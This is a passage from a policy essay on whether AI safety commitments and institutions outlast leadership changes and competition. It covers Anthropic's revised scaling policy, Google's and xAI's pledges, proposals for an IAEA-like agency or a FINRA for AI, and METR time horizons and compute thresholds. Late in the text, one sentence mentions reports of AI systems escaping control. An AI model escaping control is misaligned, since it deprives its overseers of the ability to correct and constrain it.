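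Anthropic went further in Version 3.0. It told Business Insider that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company issued Version 3.1 five weeks later.

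People who had followed the policy disagreed about whether this broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite said that the policy had always allowed revisions, including when competitors did not make similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the policy read as unconditional and that Anthropic could have stated a condition if it had meant one. Both can be right, because the text allowed revision and some people still relied on it as an unconditional commitment.

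### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders reportedly secured a condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. They later spent years negotiating for legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. The two executives who announced the change, including DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, cited global competition for AI leadership.

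Hassabis had led Google DeepMind since 2010, but a November 2026 article in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, referred to Koray Kavukcuoglu as the lab's chief. The lab published the first three versions of its safety policy between May 2024 and September 2025, and the third added new risks, such as AI systems that manipulate people. All three date from Hassabis's time, so they can't show what a successor would do with the policy.

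Musk's AI company, xAI, has had more changes of ownership than any other leading developer. It merged with his social network, X, in March 2025 and with his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. Musk controlled all three companies, so neither merger put a new person in charge.

Some of xAI's commitments weakened before either merger. The company had given up its public benefit corporation status by May 2024, and it missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety policy. The policy it published that August required, among other conditions for release, that a model lie less than half the time on an honesty test. Days after the SpaceX deal, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. The remark is weak evidence that the merger caused the problem, because it is one person's account and the problem had built up under Musk.

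### Turnover or competition

Comparing who made each promise with who weakened it helps to separate the effects of turnover from those of competition.

| Change | In charge at the promise | In charge at the change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cuts its AI ethics team, 2022 | Jack Dorsey | Elon Musk | Cost savings |
| OpenAI breaks up the team with the 20% promise, 2024 | Sam Altman | Sam Altman, with a new board | Spreading the work across other teams |
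| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | Sundar Pichai | Sundar Pichai | Global competition and national security |
| OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival does, 2025 | Sam Altman | Sam Altman | Rivals' releases |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Dario Amodei | Dario Amodei | Competition and weak regulation |

Only the Twitter cut followed a change of chief executive, coming about a week after Musk took over. The last three changes resemble the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, since companies had more to lose by keeping a promise to hold back once rivals were close behind.

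Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and these are prominent ones that may not be typical. Turnover at AI companies may look harmless only because there has been so little of it. Companies' stated reasons may also be incomplete, since "competition" is easier to admit than a leader's change of mind. Still, a safeguard designed only to stop a successor who is unwilling to keep the commitments would not have prevented the last three changes.

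### The companies' case for revising their policies

Anthropic (2026) defended its new policy by arguing that more than two years of use had exposed shortcomings in the old one. It said its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the safeguards planned for more capable models, such as protection against the best-funded state hackers, may be beyond any single company. It also argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the world may get equally dangerous models from less careful developers.

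The first two reasons are strong. A promise written in 2023 about models nobody had built was bound to contain mistakes, and holding a company to a useless test would not make anyone safer. The argument about rivals is weaker because any developer can make it at any time, and each one that does gives the others another reason to do the same. It also fits badly with the company's choice to make the promise when it already had rivals.

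The timing and direction of a change can help show whether a company is learning from evidence or backing away from its commitments. Revisions based on evidence should sometimes make a policy stricter, and the company should be able to say what it learned. Version 3.0 gives a mixed result on this test because it added outside review and public reports but removed the commitment that could have cost the company the most.

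### How well companies have kept their joint promises

The Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting the files that contain a trained model. They were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

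*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed about each commitment. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model files, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety policies by February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 policies that companies had published. It used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify,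 analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the policies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would trigger a pause.

Both studies relied on public documents, so a company that protects its models well but keeps the details secret would score badly on security, and a company whose staff ignore its well-written policy would score well. The Seoul study was also completed before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

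### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Charitable foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that these companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Founders may have given foundations their healthiest companies, which would explain some of the difference. A company's long survival also doesn't show that it kept any particular promise.

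In a separate study, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable when the foundation kept more distance from the company, for example by sharing fewer directors with it. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of safety oversight, but if it is, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a weakness.

Foundations can also act quickly. Novo Nordisk's chief executive lost his job in May 2025 after the company's share price fell sharply. That autumn the foundation, which holds about three quarters of the votes, forced out the chair and six other directors in a dispute over how fast to change the company. Its decision was not reversed, unlike that of OpenAI's board in 2023. But the foundation was trying to restore the company's commercial position, whereas an AI company's overseers would sometimes have to act against the company's commercial interests, which would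 give staff who own shares more reason to resist.

### Ben and Jerry's independent board

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to use a contract to protect its social mission under an unwilling owner. When Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board responsible for that mission. The board could go to court, but Unilever controlled the finances and appointed the chief executive.

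The arrangement lasted for two decades without a major public fight. In 2021 the independent board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would continue those sales. The board sued, failed to get an injunction and settled. It sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza, and later said Unilever had removed the chief executive for supporting the social mission. Unilever denied silencing the board and argued that the board had gone beyond the agreed mission into divisive political questions.

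Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, giving Ben & Jerry's another new owner. That month Magnum limited service on the Ben & Jerry's board to nine years, which made its chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible. Magnum called this good governance, while the brand's founders saw an attempt to take over the board. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so a new owner could not replace them this way without first changing the trust's rules.

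## Proposals for durable AI safety institutions

Supporters of most proposals for lasting AI safety institutions pick an institution that has lasted, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and ask governments to build something similar for AI. This argument by analogy works only if the conditions that have sustained the older institution would also sustain the new one.

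Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, and an international AI agency backed by an agreement on advanced chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty under which companies could train the largest models only while government testers judged the risks acceptable. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers at the industry's expense. In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a clearinghouse for AI audits in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*.

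| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would lead | What a hostile US successor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency and chip agreement | Probably member governments, as at the IAEA | Member governments | License chip exports to countries that fail inspection |
| Conditional treaty | Governments, through their AI safety institutes | The institutes, with governments enforcing their decisions | Appoint a compliant head of the US institute |
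| Joint allied project | Allied governments and companies | The US government, after consulting partners | Shut the allies out |
| Industry standards body | AI companies | Independent experts under a federal supervisor | Use the supervisor to veto strict rules |
| Audit clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | A federal office that assigns private auditors | Lower the standards for auditors |

### An international agency and a chip agreement

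The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the IAEA much of its influence, because members may not export nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which an international agency would set standards for training the most advanced models and monitor whether countries kept to them. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Because new chips quickly make old ones obsolete, a country could not ignore the agency for long by stockpiling chips.

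This continuing need for chips could hold importing countries to the agreement after a change of government, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. It would constrain the United States less, because American companies design most of the chips. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands control other essential steps in chipmaking, so in theory they could retaliate if the United States broke the agreement. But the Asian allies also rely on American military protection, as Belfield notes when discussing whether they could run a rival project.

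Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, and the summits have changed theme with each host. The agency would grow slowly in any case. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model inspection rules, longer than three US presidential terms.

The conditional treaty would give the national institutes more authority. They would set a threshold of computing power, test every model above it with access to the model's inner workings, and decide whether its risks were acceptable. If the institutes judged the risks unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the model's development. Both the United States and China would need to be members.

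Based on Nyarko's figures, such a treaty would probably last longer than an executive agreement if two thirds of the Senate approved it. But a successor could undermine it without leaving. Ministers control the budgets and senior appointments of most institutes, so they could choose a director who found every risk acceptable. Other countries might be unable to correct this because, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country.

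### A joint allied project

A joint AI project could create the jobs, contracts and equipment that a testing office lacks. Belfield models this on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost in return for contracts and access. Governments and companies would jointly buy chips, build a computing centre that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and train advanced models there under strict security.

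The partners in this project could separate more easily than those in the space station, whose American and Russian halves are hard to operate separately. The computers would be in the United States, and the US government would make the final decisions. A later president could therefore exclude the allies and keep the machines. Belfield mentions the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

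Belfield argues that a project with a clear technical lead would have more time for safety testing, and that involving several governments would make misuse harder. That may be true as long as the partners share those aims. But contractors would benefit from further construction whatever its purpose, as they did in NASA's Constellation programme. A successor who cared little about safety would also inherit some of the most powerful AI systems. Belfield also ranks the project as less feasible than leaving development to companies or to one government.

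### An industry standards body and an audit clearinghouse

An article in Lawfare argued for the FINRA idea in April 2026, and Google adopted it in June. Hassabis published his version on 14 July. Three days later, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The administration was reportedly still considering it in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

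Hassabis wants a board of independent technical experts to review models, with companies paying for the staff and computing power, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Industry funding would remove the yearly budget vote that endangers US agencies, and British executive agencies were safer when they relied less on government money. A similar arrangement has lasted through fifteen changes of president since FINRA's predecessor registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1939.

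But a federal agency would supervise the new body. In one supporter's version, the agency could "direct or veto" the body's actions, according to a critical article by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A president who controlled the agency could therefore block strict rules without abolishing either institution. The foundation also argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, and if courts agreed, an AI body with the same design would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

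The SEC would be the supervisor in the plan Bloomberg described. No other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such a body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The SEC specializes in finance, so it would have to build or borrow the ability to judge AI tests.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can seriously weaken it by refusing to cooperate. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If five companies funded an AI standards body equally and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its income. A law could make membership compulsory, but Congress would have to pass it. Rules that a few competitors write together may also break antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats as the main legal limit on self-regulation.

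The clearinghouse addresses the narrower problem of AI companies choosing their own outside auditors. Companies would instead pay a fee to a federal office, which would accredit private auditors and assign one to each job. An auditor could then report bad results with less fear of losing the client. If a later administration closed the office, the auditing firms and their experts would still exist. But paying the fee would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could withdraw and go back to choosing its own auditor.

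### Where the analogies fail

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often warn that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI changes faster, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Unlike stolen uranium, a stolen file of a trained model can also be copied any number of times, and no one can recover the copies through a chip agreement.

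Hatz defends the comparison for other purposes, such as learning from failure. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a chip agreement run by the United States and its allies in much the same way. This is a good use of history, but it gives no reason to expect an AI agency to last as long as the IAEA.

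An agreement can also stay in force without achieving its purpose. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and military uses. One was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to it while running a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, which other governments discovered only when scientists defected.

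Governments coordinate controls on exports of weapons and sensitive technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members decide everything by consensus and have no procedure for expelling anyone. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists, and other governments have had to agree on new controls outside the arrangement. If an AI agreement had the same voting rule, a hostile new government in any member country could block the updates needed as the technology changes.

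Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The case of chemical weapons only partly supports this, because governments must also be willing to act on the violations that inspectors expose. Inspectors can visit any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention at short notice, yet Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Russia protected it in the UN Security Council.

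### Weak agencies and the US–China talks

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that weak agencies will limit what the talks can achieve. Neither country has an institution with both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The US AI centre has the most testing expertise but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The US security agencies have more authority but less experience with AI models. In China, several ministries share the work and none is clearly in charge.

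The main precedent is a round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, which did not continue after Trump took office. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran the American side, without a technical agency that could carry on the work. That is plausible, but the new administration rejected much of its predecessor's AI policy and might have dropped the talks anyway. The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories had plenty of technical expertise but still ended in 1999 after accusations of spying. Stronger agencies would help when both governments want to talk, but they probably could not keep talks going once either government had turned against them.

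### Rival political strategies

One strategy is to put safety duties into statute. In Lewis's data, US agencies with a statutory basis ended at about half the rate of others, but a law can survive while its enforcement stops. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts, few of whom worked in industry, and found a consensus that lasting AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical detail. If they are right, a statute should require what a hostile minister would otherwise withhold, such as minimum staffing and the publication of test results.

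Other people put more weight on building a constituency. Eighty per cent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, according to Lawfare. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht responded to such evidence by pointing out that voters support safety rules when asked but rank other issues far above them. Leicht also thought neither US party had made AI safety part of its platform. Even if one did, the other could quickly cut back a partisan law, as happened with the Inflation Reduction Act.

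Another route Leicht describes is to propose something so cheap that neither party bothers to fight it. The unanimous committee vote for a $20 million AI centre suggests this can work for a small office. It would be much harder for rules that cost companies money or delay their products.

Leicht also warned against pursuing strict state laws, since opponents could use any bad result to discredit AI safety in general. California passed SB 53 later that year, and it is still in force, but Trump and members of Congress have tried to block state AI laws, which is the sort of backlash Leicht feared.

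Insulating experts from politicians has become harder in the United States. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect two Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. Lewis found that agencies whose leaders had fixed terms lasted longer, but his data end in 1997, when the law protected many such leaders more strongly against dismissal, so fixed terms may now do less to help agencies last.

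Spreading the work across countries protects it from any one government. If three AI safety institutes each had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next change of government, and their chances were independent, at least one would survive more than 99 per cent of the time. Their chances are not independent, however, because governments influence each other, as they did when Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months. A surviving institute also might not be able to replace the others. Britain's institute, for example, can test an unreleased American model only if the company gives it access.

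Commitments that demand little are the easiest to keep. The international scientific report on AI risks has continued partly because it requires so little agreement among governments, and Koremenos's work on fixed terms suggests that governments will accept more if they can renegotiate later. But a commitment that demands little enough for a hostile government to keep may not restrain that government. If the commitment also needs renewal, the government can end it by doing nothing.

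Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advises advocates on what to do when no strategy has much support. They can try to persuade officials and the public, or look for policies that reduce AI risks and also serve goals the government already has, such as preparing for cyberattacks on power or water systems. They can also draft laws in advance, so the drafts are ready when an accident or a startling new AI ability makes politicians care again.

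Trump's request for a safety pact in September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping control, shows that political openings for safety measures do occur. Leicht thinks relying on them is dangerous because the first serious accident could be a catastrophe. But people who draft a law early can still argue for it before any accident happens.

### How much AI could change in one term

Any rule that outlasts a government must also cope with how AI changes in that time. The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

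At that pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would double about 13.3 times in a four-year term (48 months ÷ 3.6), a roughly 10,000-fold increase. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Four more years of the same growth would take them to tasks that need about 140 years of one person's full-time work. No one could time a human on such a task, so the measure would have stopped being useful long before then.

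Growth in METR's time horizons may not continue at tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024, a rate that would produce roughly 80-fold growth over four years instead of 10,000-fold. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, though METR's November figure still implies about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar acceleration in 2024 on a different measure, so the rate has already changed at least once.

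A model with a time horizon 10,000 times longer would not be 10,000 times more capable or dangerous. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure can show how many times better one AI model is than another. Still, even if time horizons only tripled each year, a test that was hard at the start of a presidency would probably be easy by the end.

### Rules based on computing power

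Many laws and proposals regulate models by the computing power used to train them, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Biden's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. Proposals for international agreements suggest thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

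In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI. A threshold meant to cover the most powerful models may therefore have missed several of them within three years, even though no government had weakened it.

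Whether it did depends on what counts as training. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of data and then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count the second stage. SB 53 counts it, along with any other major changes the developer makes. The EU's AI Act also counts work to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data, and its threshold for models with "systemic risk" is only 10^25.

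Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model if Kaplan's figures include the second stage, but some may fall within it if the figures exclude that stage. Either way, a model well below California's threshold could be above Europe's. Under California's law, a large company that has trained even one model above the threshold must still publish a safety policy, but it must publish a report with a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold.

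Better training methods will make the problem worse. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations at the start of a four-year term would take about 8 × 10^22 by the end. Of the thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues list, only the lowest would still cover a model with that ability, and it would also cover many harmless models.

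The same trend weakens the case for a chip agreement. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Kaplan wrote that algorithms had contributed most of the recent progress, but that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Control over chips may therefore remain useful for slowing a country's research even if it no longer helps identify dangerous models.

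### Keeping the rules up to date

Legislators can let officials change a threshold without passing a new law. The EU AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, and Biden's executive order on AI gave it to the commerce secretary. Officials can act faster than a legislature, but a later government hostile to the rules could use the same power to weaken them quickly. Raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 operations could exempt every existing model. A law could let officials lower the threshold but not raise it, though a threshold set too low by mistake would then be hard to correct.

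Scheduled reviews leave less to the successor's discretion. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed call for reviews at intervals ranging from a couple of months to a year. At the latest pace METR reports, time horizons would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews. More frequent reviews would keep up better, but they would take up much of a small office's time and give companies more chances to lobby. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes, and the definitions stay the same unless the legislature acts. Britain's climate committee likewise can only advise on carbon budgets.

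A rule could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, however little computing power it used. Such a rule would depend on imperfect tests. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. METR reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure. The developer also has to train a model, at least in part, before anyone can test it, and by then someone could steal it.

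Trump's order of June 2026 already uses a trigger of this kind. Security agencies, working with the AI centre, are to set a classified benchmark for hacking ability that determines which models the voluntary framework covers. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the government knows about these abilities. But it would also let a later administration raise the benchmark until the framework covered almost no models, and people outside the government might never find out.
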